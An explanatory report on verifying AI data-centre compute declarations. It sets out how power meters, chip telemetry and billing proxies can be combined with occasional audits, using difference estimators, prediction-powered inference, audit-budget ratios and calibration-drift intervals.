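# Calibrating continuous monitoring of AI compute and deployment against occasional audits

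## What is monitored, what is audited, and why the two are combined

Compute monitoring means checking from outside how much computing an AI data centre does and what that computing is for. The verifier, which might be a regulator, another government or an international body, checks what the operator declares about the chips it runs. The verifier can continuously log a proxy, an easily measured signal such as power draw that stands in for a quantity that is hard to observe. It can also carry out occasional audits, which take more effort but observe the quantity itself, for example by inspecting code or re-running one of the operator's jobs. Calibration means using audited or otherwise known cases to set the rule that turns proxy readings into estimates of that quantity.

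### Thresholds that rest on self-reports

Much of the interest in such checks comes from laws that set thresholds in FLOP. A FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and is the usual unit for an amount of AI computing. Lawmakers treat the computing that went into a model as a rough guide to its capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, defends this choice partly on the grounds that developers can estimate the figure before training starts and outsiders can in principle check it. The study also warns that the link between computing and capability has weakened.

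The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider calculates that number itself. It must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold and keep records of its estimation method, according to a law firm's summary, WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and applies some duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement to address opposition, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

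Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compared the EU's rules, a US executive order revoked in January 2025 and the UK's voluntary arrangements. All three relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves, and none included an independent technical way to check them. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no threshold regime that imposes an obligation on compute used to run models rather than build them.

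Self-reports may be good enough for a regulator overseeing a company that fears fines, but they are not much use to a party that distrusts the operator. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of its computing to serve users and 20% for training, while the whole facility works on one large training run. Its paperwork would look the same if the claim were true. The UN Scientific Advisory Board similarly argues in *Verification of Frontier AI* that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside verification.

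### Training, inference and the count of operations

Training builds or alters a model, and inference runs a finished model to produce outputs. In training, the chips pass data forward through the model, compare the result with the desired one, and then work backward to find how each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) should change. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) note in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the backward pass takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass. Inference needs only the forward pass.

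One simple method estimates training compute from a model's design. A forward pass takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and training takes about six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would therefore need about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. The other method uses the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the hours they ran, and their utilisation (the fraction of peak speed they achieved).

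Utilisation is hard to determine in the hardware route. Chips rarely approach their advertised peak, because they wait for memory, for scheduling and for data from other chips. The "GPU utilisation" figure in monitoring software (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the usual AI chip) does not help much. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) explains that it measures the time a chip was active, not how efficiently it computed, so a chip can look fully busy while doing a small part of the arithmetic it could do. The peak also depends on the format in which the chip stores numbers. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists peaks for Nvidia's A100 chip from 19.5 trillion operations a second in a 32-bit format to 624 trillion in an 8-bit one.

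### Six proxies

| Proxy | What it measures | Who controls the instrument | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power meter | Electricity drawn by a building or a group of racks | The verifier, if it fits and seals its own meter | Which model is running; how many operations each joule paid for |
| Current at a single chip | Fast fluctuations in the chip's supply cable | The verifier, with a clamp-on probe | The content of the work; what the other chips are doing |
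| On-chip telemetry | Power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and similar readings | The operator, through its software | Code, training data or model; whether the readings are genuine |
| Network traffic | Volume and timing of data passing between chips | Usually the operator | What the chips compute with the data |
| Active chip-hours | How many chips were in use and for how long | The cloud provider or operator, through billing records | How hard the chips worked; chips outside the records |
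| Volume of requests served | Requests answered or tokens produced | The operator or an intermediary | Computing per request; training; use that bypasses the counter |

To a verifier that distrusts the operator, who controls the measuring instrument matters as much as how precise it is. On-chip telemetry consists of readings that the chip reports about itself. Rahman and Tajdari used nine of these readings, sampled once a second, which put no measurable burden on the chip and do not reveal the model or its data. But an operator that owns the hardware also controls the software that delivers the readings, so Rahman and Tajdari assume that a mechanism in the chip prevents the operator from switching off or altering the readings.

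An off-chip sensor, such as a current probe or power meter, avoids that assumption because it is a separate instrument that the verifier can control. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, favour a meter clamped to an input cable for this reason, and they count network taps among the channels that require trust in the operator's hardware or staff. The UN advisers are more hopeful about networks and describe add-on bandwidth monitors that detect tampering and attest to their own measurements, though neither these nor similar power meters could attest to the computation inside the chip.

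The sensors that are easiest to secure tend to sit far from the chips. A meter at the rack or facility input might take ten samples a second of a signal that combines many machines and has been smoothed by power supplies and wiring. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and sampled it ten million times a second. This gives a far more detailed record, but it covers only one chip, and a large data centre holds many thousands.

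Business records are even cheaper to use because cloud companies already collect chip-hours for billing, Ansari notes, but each company's records cover only its own customers and miss privately owned machines. Request counts don't show how much computing was used, which also depends on the size of the model. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many different models, reports about two trillion tokens a day. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) uses this figure as a yardstick for large-scale inference. By the rule of two FLOP per active parameter per token, a model with a hundred times as many active parameters would need a hundred times as much computing to process the same two trillion tokens.

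### What a verifier can ask of a proxy

Monitoring compute involves measuring how much computing took place and classifying what kind it was. Energy is the natural proxy for the amount because every operation uses some. For classification, the pattern of power use over time matters more than the total. Training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), but facility power can drop towards 20–25% of its maximum within seconds when a large share of the chips pause. Power use during inference varies randomly rather than being driven by a scheduler.

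A large training run alternates between calculation and communication roughly once a second. Kimpson et al. built a detector for this cycle and tested it on simulated power data for a facility. They acknowledge that it responds to the periodic schedule rather than to training itself, so other machinery with a similar cycle would also trigger it.

The verifier also wants to know how much deployment a facility supports, meaning how widely people or other software use the models it runs. Counts of requests or tokens are the closest measures. Power readings are a poor substitute, since a small model that serves millions of people may draw less power than a large one that serves few.

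The verifier still has to check whether the activity matches the declaration, but can do so without recognising every possible kind of work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) has the verifier record proxy data while the operator runs known, declared work, then compare later readings with that reference recording. A mismatch means that something undeclared may be running, but it doesn't identify the work, so someone still has to investigate. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) likewise lists classifying workloads and verifying them as separate unsolved problems.

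An instrument can be useful for one of these questions but not another. Kimpson's probe responds to rapid changes in current and has no voltage channel, so it can record the pattern of a job but cannot measure the total energy used to estimate FLOP. Chip-hours give an upper bound on the amount of computing but do not show what kind it was.

### Forms of audit

Audits resolve ambiguities that proxies leave, most directly through temporary access to the operator's code or machines. Inspectors can read the program behind a job or use the chips to make a reference recording. The operator earns no money from the chips while inspectors use them, and inspectors who read a developer's code may also learn its trade secrets. Operators therefore have commercial reasons to resist, and governments may have military reasons. The UN advisers describe a trade-off between transparency and security, since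 even a facility's location or capacity can reveal sensitive information.

Re-running sampled jobs is a narrower check, in which the verifier picks past work at random, repeats it, and compares the results. For inference, this takes little compute. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* estimates that checking 50 batches of requests would take about 0.001% of the daily compute behind OpenRouter-scale traffic, and that a much heavier check of 500 batches of very long texts would take about 0.16%. A handful of ordinary server processors could handle the lighter check, and roughly 275 could handle the heavier one. Access is harder to arrange than compute, because the verifier needs both the model and the original request to repeat a job.

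Training jobs raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that developers keep a transcript of each training run, including its data, its settings and intermediate versions of the model. The verifier and developer would then jointly confirm that the training described in the transcript produces the model. Where possible, they would exchange hashes (short digital fingerprints) instead of the material itself. Shavit says any workable system must keep the risk of leaking proprietary information low.

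Under the same proposal, each chip would occasionally log a snapshot of the model in its memory, and inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips and match the snapshots to declared training runs. Inspectors would not have to watch everything, but the chips would need firmware that the operator cannot alter. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold lacked the necessary security features.

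On-site inspection may be the weakest check if inspectors have no special equipment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. Inspectors can still count chips and check the seals on a meter, but each visit requires trained staff. The UN advisers see an advantage in hardware-based checks because these do not depend on auditors keeping up as deployments grow in size and number.

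### From a meter reading to an audited estimate

Kimpson, Baker and Graham, in their paper on covert compute, write the relation between power and computing as

P = rF + P₀

where P is power in watts, F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy in joules that each operation costs, and P₀ covers everything else, including cooling and the draw of idle chips. The verifier reads P and wants F, which equals (P − P₀)/r. The meter supplies neither r nor P₀.

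Suppose the meter at a data centre shows an average of 10 megawatts over an hour (the numbers here are invented for easy arithmetic). During an earlier audit, inspectors found that the facility drew 3 megawatts with no jobs running. They then had the operator run a training job whose operations they had counted, and calculated that each operation used 1.4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Subtracting the idle draw leaves 7 megawatts for computing, or 5 × 10^18 operations a second. A single training run using all of that would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days.

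*LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a dataset of chip power recordings, includes a calibration of this kind from real hardware. On an H200 chip fine-tuning models (training existing models further), each training step used about 2,176 joules plus 4.52 joules for every trillion FLOP. This linear fit explained 99.2% of the variation in the measurements. A step that used 11,200 joules would therefore have performed about 2 × 10^15 FLOP. The fit applies to one type of chip and one method of fine-tuning, running known jobs.

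Outside such conditions, r varies with the number format, the values the chip multiplies, where the data sits in memory and the chip's voltage. Kimpson and his co-authors cite an analysis of an older manufacturing process in which arithmetic and on-chip memory access used anywhere from 0.03 to 100 picojoules per operation. If new software at the imagined data centre cut the energy per operation from 1.4 to 1.12 picojoules, the meter could still show 10 megawatts while the old rule would miss a fifth of the computing. This kind of change over time in the relation between a proxy and the quantity it stands for is called drift.

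The estimate also depends on the activity mix, which is the shares of training, inference and non-AI work at the facility. If half of the 7 megawatts goes to inference, and inference uses twice as much energy per operation as training, the hourly reading stays the same but the total falls from 5 × 10^18 to 3.75 × 10^18 operations a second. Training accounts for 2.5 × 10^18 of these, so the run now needs about 46 days to reach the threshold.

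Finally, the verifier can compare its estimate with the operator's declaration. This check, called compute accounting, tests whether the declared uses of computing add up to the estimated total. The original calibration gives an estimate of 1.8 × 10^22 operations for the hour. If the operator declares jobs totaling 1.5 × 10^22 operations, a sixth of the estimate has no declared use. The gap could come from hidden work or an outdated calibration, and the verifier needs another audit to find out which.

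## How a few audits correct a continuous record

With a calibration from one audit, the verifier can interpret the meter's readings but can't tell how far off that interpretation is in weeks that nobody inspected. The standard statistical remedy is to audit a few weeks chosen at random, compare each result with the proxy's estimate for the same week, and use the average difference to correct the record for the whole year.

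### The difference estimator

Suppose a power meter and its calibration rule give an average estimate of 100 units of computing a week over 52 weeks (invented numbers again). Inspectors audit six of those weeks and find amounts that differ from the proxy estimates by +22, +2, −5, +16, +10 and +3 units. These differences average +8, so the corrected estimate is 108 units a week, or 5,616 for the year.

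In symbols, let Ŷ be the proxy estimate for a week and Y the amount that an audit of that week would find. The difference estimator of the weekly average is

average of Ŷ over all weeks + average of (Y − Ŷ) over the audited weeks

The correction works because the audited weeks are drawn at random. If every week has the same chance of an audit, the average gap in the audited weeks, averaged over all possible draws, equals the average gap in all 52. Adding that gap to the proxy average cancels Ŷ and leaves the average of Y. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) makes this argument for surveys, with a machine-learning model's predictions in place of the meter. The proxy doesn't have to be accurate. If the meter broke and showed zero every week, the formula would return the average of the six audits.

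The argument depends on each week's computing being fixed before the verifier draws the weeks to audit. This holds when the verifier picks past weeks and inspects what remains of them, such as code, logs and jobs it can re-run. It fails if the operator learns that an audit is coming and changes what it runs.

Any single draw can still miss, and the likely size of the miss depends on how widely the gaps scatter. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, gives the variance of the estimate, whose square root is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between estimate and truth:

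standard error = S × √((1 − n/N)/n)

Here n is the number of audited weeks, N the number of weeks in the record, and S the standard deviation of the gaps. With S = 10, six audits and 52 weeks, the standard error is about 3.8 units. Without the proxy, the verifier would have only the six audited amounts to average, and S would be the standard deviation of weekly computing. If that is 30 units, the standard error is about 11.5, and the verifier would have to audit 28 of the 52 weeks to reduce it to 3.8.

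The formula does not include the average size of the gaps. If a proxy reads exactly 50 units too high every week, its gaps do not vary, and one audit corrects it perfectly. A proxy that is right on average but whose gaps have a standard deviation of 40 would raise the standard error to 15.4, and the verifier would do better to ignore it.

Extra audits reduce the standard error slowly. Cutting it from 3.8 to 1.9 takes 18 audits instead of six. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for this kind of planning calculation. The length of the record hardly matters, because precision depends largely on the number of audits, not the fraction audited. Six audits spread over ten years of weekly records would give a standard error of 4.1, only slightly above 3.8. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history from Statistics Canada, traces this point to the early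 days of probability sampling.

In practice the verifier also has to estimate S from the same six audits. With so few observations, the usual 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors to each side, compared with 1.96 for a large sample. Even this wider interval assumes that the gaps roughly follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. In the example, it runs from about 98 to 118 units a week.

### From double sampling to prediction-powered inference

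In 1938 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published a theory of double sampling, in which a survey collects cheap data on a large sample of people and expensive data on a smaller sample drawn from it. *Paradigms in Statistical Inference for Finite Populations*, a history of the field, counts this as his last contribution to survey sampling. His published lectures, Neyman (1952), call double sampling the Friedman-Wilcox method.

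Cassel, Särndal and Wretman first published the difference estimator in 1976. In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and four co-authors arrived at the same formula under the name prediction-powered inference, or PPI. They combined a cheap measurement, the output of a machine-learning model, with a costly one, a trusted label such as a human expert's judgement. Mozer shows that the two formulas for an average are identical and argues that the two research communities have lost something by working apart. The newer community added easy-to-use software and methods for quantities other than averages. A verifier could use these methods to estimate, say, the level of computing that a facility exceeds in only one week out of twenty.

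Survey statisticians treat the 52 weeks as fixed and the random choice of which weeks to audit as the only source of chance, so their estimate describes that year at that facility, whereas PPI treats the weeks as a sample from a longer-running process and estimates a property of that process. The survey approach is better suited to checking a declaration about a particular year, and it requires no assumptions about how the operator schedules its work.

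None of this work used data from AI facilities. The proofs establish how the error depends on the quality of the proxy, and the tests used data such as protein structures and tax returns. Finding out how good a proxy power draw is requires measurements on chips.

### How often to audit when logging also costs money

The worked case took the 52 weekly readings as free. A verifier that pays for sensors, storage and analysts has to divide a budget between logging and auditing, and the best division depends on how closely the proxy tracks the audited quantity. Let r be the correlation between the two and σ² the variance of the true amount. The proxy accounts for a share r² of that variance and misses the remaining 1 − r². For a properly scaled proxy with n audits and N logged periods, the variance of the estimate is approximately

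(1 − r²)σ²/n + r²σ²/N

Audits reduce the first term and logging reduces the second. One more audit lowers the variance by about (1 − r²)σ²/n², and one more logged period lowers it by about r²σ²/N². The verifier spends its money best when the last dollar spent on either buys the same reduction. Dividing each reduction by its cost and setting the two equal gives the best ratio of audits to logged periods:

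n/N = √( ((1 − r²)/r²) × (proxy cost/audit cost) )

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives an equivalent rule for testing AI models, where a cheap automated rater scores every answer and a more expensive one checks a sample. The budget formulas in *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) lead to the same ratio. With r = 0.95 and audits 1,000 times as expensive as a logged period, that ratio is about one audit per 96 periods. The table gives the number of logged periods per audit for other cases.

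| Correlation r | Audit costs 100 times a logged period | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 18 | 58 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 42 | 133 |
| 0.95 | 30 | 96 | 304 |
| 0.99 | 70 | 222 | 702 |

The spacing between audits grows with the square root of the price of an audit, so a hundredfold rise in price increases the spacing only tenfold. Audits take most of the money even when they are rare. If an audit costs a thousand times as much as one period of monitoring and takes place once every 96 periods, audits use about 91% of the budget.

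The ratio is more useful across many similar facilities than as a timetable for one. For a single facility logged by the week, one audit per 96 periods means one in nearly two years, and the verifier cannot tell from a single gap between audit and record how widely such gaps vary. The relation between power and computing may also drift between audits. A verifier with 50 similar facilities has 2,600 facility-weeks a year and would audit 27 of them at the same ratio, which is enough to be usable if the meters at all 50 err in similar ways.

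The formula also needs r, which nobody knows before the first audits. Angelopoulos and colleagues call their rules "oracle" policies for this reason. *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* recommends spending part of the budget on a pilot stage and using the results to plan the rest.

### Gaps that differ between kinds of work

A correction that gives the right total for the year can still give wrong figures for parts of it. Suppose the proxy reads 10 units low in training weeks and 10 units high in inference weeks, and the year has 26 of each. The gaps average zero, so the correction changes nothing and the total is right. But the weekly estimate is 10 units too low for training and 10 too high for inference, so the difference between them is off by 20. Mozer analyses the same problem in randomised experiments where a model scores an outcome such as essay quality, and shows that collecting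 more audits does not shrink this error.

The verifier can solve this by correcting each kind of week separately, but each correction then uses fewer audits. If each kind gets three audits and the gaps within each kind still have a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of each kind's weekly average is 5.4. The verifier also has to know which weeks belong to which kind, and it may have only the operator's declaration as evidence.

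A correction based on one period's audits becomes inaccurate in another period if the activity mix changes. If training takes up half of the weeks one year and nine-tenths the next, the average gap rises from zero to 8 units, and the first year's correction leaves the second year's estimate 8 units a week too low. New random audits would reflect the new mix without anyone having to measure it.

When the verifier can tell in advance where the proxy is unreliable, it should send more inspectors there, a rule Neyman worked out in 1934. Suppose 40 weeks of steady work have gaps with a standard deviation of 5, and 12 weeks of mixed work have gaps with a standard deviation of 20. Six audits drawn from the whole year give a standard error of 4.1. Drawing three from each group, and weighting each group's result by its number of weeks, reduces the standard error to 3.1. Angelopoulos and colleagues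 extend the rule to individual cases: the chance of an audit should rise in proportion to the typical size of the expected gap, up to a cut-off beyond which every case is audited.

A verifier might also drop the proxy for some kinds of work. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) proves that when predictions track the truth in some cases and move opposite to it in others, using only the predictions that track it can help more than using all of them.

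### Judging the proxy with very few audits

*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) multiplies the proxy's contribution by a weight, λ. A weight of one gives the difference estimator used so far, and a weight of zero gives the average of the audits alone. The best weight depends on how the proxy and audit measurements vary together. If a meter reads 30% low every week, a weight of about 1.43 would remove the error entirely.

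According to the abstract of *PPI++*, its intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *No Free Lunch* that this guarantee holds only as the number of labels grows large, whereas people want the method when labels are scarce. The analyst has to estimate the weight λ from the same few audits, and a bad estimate adds error. *No Free Lunch* proves that, for normally distributed data, the weighted version beats the plain average of audits only if the proxy's correlation with the audit results exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.5 for six audits. A more cautious procedure splits the audits in half, estimates the weight on one half and applies it to the other, then swaps them. With six audits its threshold is 1, which no proxy can exceed.

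Estimating the weight from a few audits adds error even when the proxy is good. In the worked case, a properly scaled proxy has a correlation of about 0.94. By Mani and colleagues' formula, estimating the weight from six audits gives a standard error of about 8.6, compared with 4.1 if the weight is fixed at one in advance and 12.2 for the audits alone. These figures are slightly higher than the earlier ones because they are calculated for an unlimited record. A verifier with good laboratory evidence about its meter would therefore do better to fix the weight in advance. *FAB-PPI* is a compromise that uses prior knowledge of the proxy's quality in the calculation. With a suitable prior, it falls back on ordinary PPI when that knowledge turns out to be wrong.

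Mani and colleagues also tested the weighted method on predictions of protein structure that had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth. It improved on the plain average only with at least 10 labels, or at least 20 with the split procedure. The formula for normally distributed data gives thresholds of 4 and 8. With 20 labels, the unsplit version's intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than ordinary intervals did.

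A related mistake is to fit the calibration rule to the same audits that later correct it. If an analyst fits a straight line to six audited weeks by least squares, the gaps in those weeks average exactly zero, however large they are in the other 46. A more flexible rule could pass through all six points and appear to have no error. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoid this by rotating which data are used for fitting. With six audits, an analyst could fit the rule to five, measure the gap on the sixth, and repeat until each audit has been left out once. Zrnic and Candès found that rotation uses the data better than setting some aside permanently for fitting. *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026) notes that the problem remains in pipelines that reuse the data and run only once.

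### Audits triggered by alarms

In practice, inspectors choose some of their visits because something looks wrong, rather than at random. In the weeks that set off an alarm, the proxy is likely to be unusually far from the true value.

Suppose four weeks in the year trigger alarms and have an average gap of 30 units, while the gaps in the other 48 weeks average zero. The true average gap is 120/52, or about 2.3 units. Inspectors audit all four alarm weeks and two quiet ones, and find no gap in the quiet ones. The plain average of the six audited gaps is 20 units, so using it to correct the record would make the estimate almost 18 units a week too high.

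The verifier corrects this by weighting: it divides each gap by the probability that its week was selected for audit, adds up the results and divides by the total number of weeks. The alarm weeks were certain to be audited, so each counts once. Each quiet week had a 2 in 48 chance, so each audited quiet week counts 24 times. The weighted sum is 120, and dividing by 52 gives the right answer of 2.3.

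The weighted estimate is less stable. A stray gap of 10 units in one quiet audit now moves the weekly average by 4.6 units. If gaps in the quiet weeks have a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is 6.4. Weighting cannot help if inspectors visit only alarm weeks, because the quiet weeks then have no chance of selection. The verifier must also know the selection probabilities. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) states that, for this kind of weighting, selection may depend on anything already in the record, including the proxy reading, but may not otherwise depend on the value that the check will reveal. An inspector who picks quiet weeks on a hunch breaks this condition.

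Tax authorities have faced this problem for decades. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes two separate audit programmes at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). One examines about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year, almost line by line, to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. The other targets suspicious returns to recover money, and the IRS does not use its results to estimate unpaid tax from misreported personal income. Some people criticise the random programme because it burdens honest taxpayers.

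Working with the IRS, Henderson and colleagues used random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate programmes that try both to recover money and to estimate total underpayment. Always picking the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered a lot of money but gave substantially biased estimates of the total. Adding even a small share of random picks greatly reduced the bias but wasn't guaranteed to remove it. Their own method makes suspicious returns more likely to be selected, gives the others a known chance too, and then weights the results. It recovered about as much money as the alternatives and gave unbiased estimates, but with more variance. A verifier of AI computing could choose its inspections in the same way, but it might have only six a year to learn from, compared with thousands of tax audits.

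### Errors in the audits themselves

All of these formulas treat audits as error-free. Random errors in audits do limited harm, because they only add to the scatter of the gaps. If each audit in the worked case had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 units, the standard error would rise from 3.8 to 4.3.

Consistent mistakes are worse because more audits don't remove them. If every inspection misses 5 units a week because some machines are absent from the records, the final estimate will be 5 units too low. The IRS has the same problem and, according to Henderson and colleagues, adjusts its figures for differences in audit depth and for misreporting that audits rarely find. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* proposes combining several imperfect measurements when no error-free one exists. For AI computing, these might be a code inspection, a re-run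 of sampled jobs and a chip count. The measurements would have to fail in different ways, since two methods that miss the same machines will give similar wrong results.

### Estimating a total and catching a violation

A schedule that gives a good annual total can be a poor way to catch an operator breaking an agreement. Suppose undeclared training takes place in 4 of the 52 weeks and any audit of those weeks would reveal it. Six random audits miss all four with probability

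(46 × 45 × 44 × 43)/(52 × 51 × 50 × 49) ≈ 0.60

so the chance of catching at least one is about 40%. If an audit recognises a violation only four times out of five, the chance drops to 33%. For 95% confidence with perfect audits, inspectors would have to visit 27 weeks, more than half the year.

The corrected total would not expose the violation either. If each of the four weeks contained an extra 30 units of computing, the weekly average would rise by only 2.3 units, which is less than the standard error of 3.8.

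Alarms can help a great deal if they respond to the violation. Suppose the proxy flags eight weeks, including three of the four violating ones. The verifier audits three of the flagged weeks and three of the other 44, choosing at random within each group. Its chance of finding at least one violation rises to 83%, and because it knows every week's chance of selection, it can still weight the results to estimate the total. But if none of the eight flagged weeks contains a violation, the same plan catches one only 25% of the time, which is worse than choosing all six weeks at random from the full 52.

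## How fast a calibration goes out of date

A verifier interprets this week's meter reading using a calibration that inspectors made weeks or months ago. Random audits correct the yearly total even if the calibration worsens during the year, but they don't correct the latest reading. How long the calibration stays usable depends on what has changed since the last audit: the instrument, the energy each operation uses, or the mix of work at the facility.

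### Kinds of drift

A power meter that read correctly in January may read 3% high in June because its parts age. *Good Measurement Practice for Assignment and Adjustment of Calibration Intervals* (2019), from the US standards institute NIST, recommends periodic recalibration because measurement processes often deteriorate with time or use. Only a change in the error matters here, since the calibration already accounts for a constant one. For chips' own power readings, *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites Nvidia documentation for an error of about ±5%. Kimpson and colleagues used the same figure in their study of covert compute, but they note that Nvidia documented it for much older chips. A verifier can test its own meter against a reference instrument without knowing what the chips are running, so instrument drift is the easiest kind to correct.

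The relation between power and computing can change much more. Kimpson and colleagues tested an Nvidia A100 chip multiplying matrices under 60 combinations of number format, memory location and numerical values. With the other factors held fixed, the format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, the values by 1.88 and the memory location by 1.04. Even within 16-bit formats, energy use ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 joules per trillion operations. Idle power also varied, from 62.9 watts on a cold chip to 96.2 watts just after heavy work. The tests covered only matrix multiplication, not whole training or inference jobs, and the team expects memory location to matter far more in jobs that spend most of their time fetching data.

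*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that operations per second rise in proportion to clock speed, but power does not. An operator can therefore make a calibration obsolete in a day by changing the clock speed or number format in a software update, without replacing or moving any chips.

The mix of work a chip does can change while the power drawn by each kind of work stays the same. Machine-learning researchers call this label shift. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, considers label shift a suitable assumption when the category causes the signal, as a disease causes symptoms. The kind of work a chip does causes its power draw in the same way. A change in the relation between work and power draw is usually called concept shift or concept drift, although *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" for both kinds of change.

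### A worked change in the activity mix

Suppose training costs 1.0 joule per trillion FLOP and inference costs 2.5. These figures are invented, though they are of the same order as the A100 measurements. If s is the share of operations that go to training, the facility's average cost in joules per trillion FLOP is

1.0 × s + 2.5 × (1 − s)

The average energy per unit of computing is 1.45 when training makes up 70% of the workload and 2.05 when it makes up 30%. The verifier divides the metered energy by this factor to estimate computing. If inspectors set the factor at 1.45 and training then falls to 30%, the estimate is about 41% too high. If they set it at 2.05 and training rises to 70%, the estimate is about 29% too low.

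| Training's actual share of operations | Actual cost (joules per trillion FLOP) | Error with a factor of 1.45 | Error with a factor of 2.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.15 | −21% | −44% |
| 70% | 1.45 | 0 | −29% |
| 50% | 1.75 | +21% | −15% |
| 30% | 2.05 | +41% | 0 |
| 10% | 2.35 | +62% | +15% |

With the factor at 1.45, a shift of just under ten percentage points in the mix is enough to push the estimate 10% off.

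The error is worse for training alone, which the legal thresholds are based on. At 70% training, a facility uses 145 joules for every 100 trillion FLOP. A verifier that still applies the factor of 2.05 estimates 71 trillion FLOP. If it also assumes that 30% of this was training, it estimates 21 trillion FLOP of training, when the true figure is 70 trillion.

The shares in this calculation have to be shares of operations. Inspectors may find it easier to measure each kind of work's share of energy, but those shares give the wrong factor in the formula above. If training takes 70% of the energy, the correct factor is 1.22 joules per trillion FLOP, but using 70% in the formula would give 1.45 and an estimate 16% too low.

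### What the meter leaves open

Suppose that when inspectors left the same facility, 70% of its computing was training and it used 145 joules a second to perform 100 trillion FLOP a second. The meter now shows 205 joules a second. The operator may be doing 41% more computing with the same mix, or the same amount with training down to 30%. It is also possible that neither the amount nor the mix has changed, and new software makes every operation use 41% more energy. Averaging over more weeks does not distinguish these cases, because all three give the same reading.

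A change can also leave the meter reading the same, as when each operation takes less energy and a facility does more computing on the same 10 megawatts. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes the general case, in which data from before and after a change look identical unless you look at the labels. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) creates this kind of drift to test a method for deciding when to intervene. It keeps the inputs the same and changes the correct label for a growing share of them.

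Changes that do show up in the proxy are still worth watching. When true labels arrive late, a shift in the inputs can be an early indicator, according to *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020). For a verifier, the jump from 145 to 205 is a good reason to send inspectors, but it doesn't justify a new estimate before they report.

### An interval for gradual drift

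If the relation changes slowly and in no particular direction, the verifier can work out how long a calibration will last. Right after an audit, the estimate has only the audit's own error. Each week then adds a small random change. If these changes are independent, their variances add up, so after T weeks

variance of the error = audit variance + T × drift variance per week

*Calibration Intervals from Variables Data*, a paper on measuring instruments, combines the same two sources of uncertainty, the initial measurement and the drift since then. Tavella, Bobbio and Montefusco (1996), in *A stochastic approach to the determination of calibration intervals*, likewise treat an instrument's state as a random process.

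For 95% confidence, the verifier should recalibrate when 1.96 times the standard deviation reaches the largest error it can tolerate. Solving for T gives

T = ((tolerance/1.96)² − audit variance)/drift variance per week

If the tolerance is 10% at 95% confidence, the total error variance can be at most (10/1.96)², or about 26 squared percentage points. An audit with a standard error of 3% accounts for 9 of these, which leaves about 17 for drift. The calibration therefore lasts about 17 weeks if drift adds 1 squared percentage point of variance a week, and about 4 weeks if it adds 4.

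Even a perfect audit would keep the calibration within the 10% tolerance for only 26 weeks, up from 17 with the 3% audit. An audit with a standard error above 5.1% could not meet that tolerance even on the day it took place. The 3% audit could not meet a 5% tolerance at all, but it would meet a 20% tolerance for 95 weeks.

For a single facility, drift may require more frequent audits than cost alone would suggest. The earlier budget example called for one audit every 96 weeks, whereas a 17-week limit means about three a year. For 50 facilities that drift independently, that is about 150 audits a year instead of 27. If the facilities run the same chips and software, the verifier may learn something about the others from auditing one, but somebody would have to show that their calibrations drift together.

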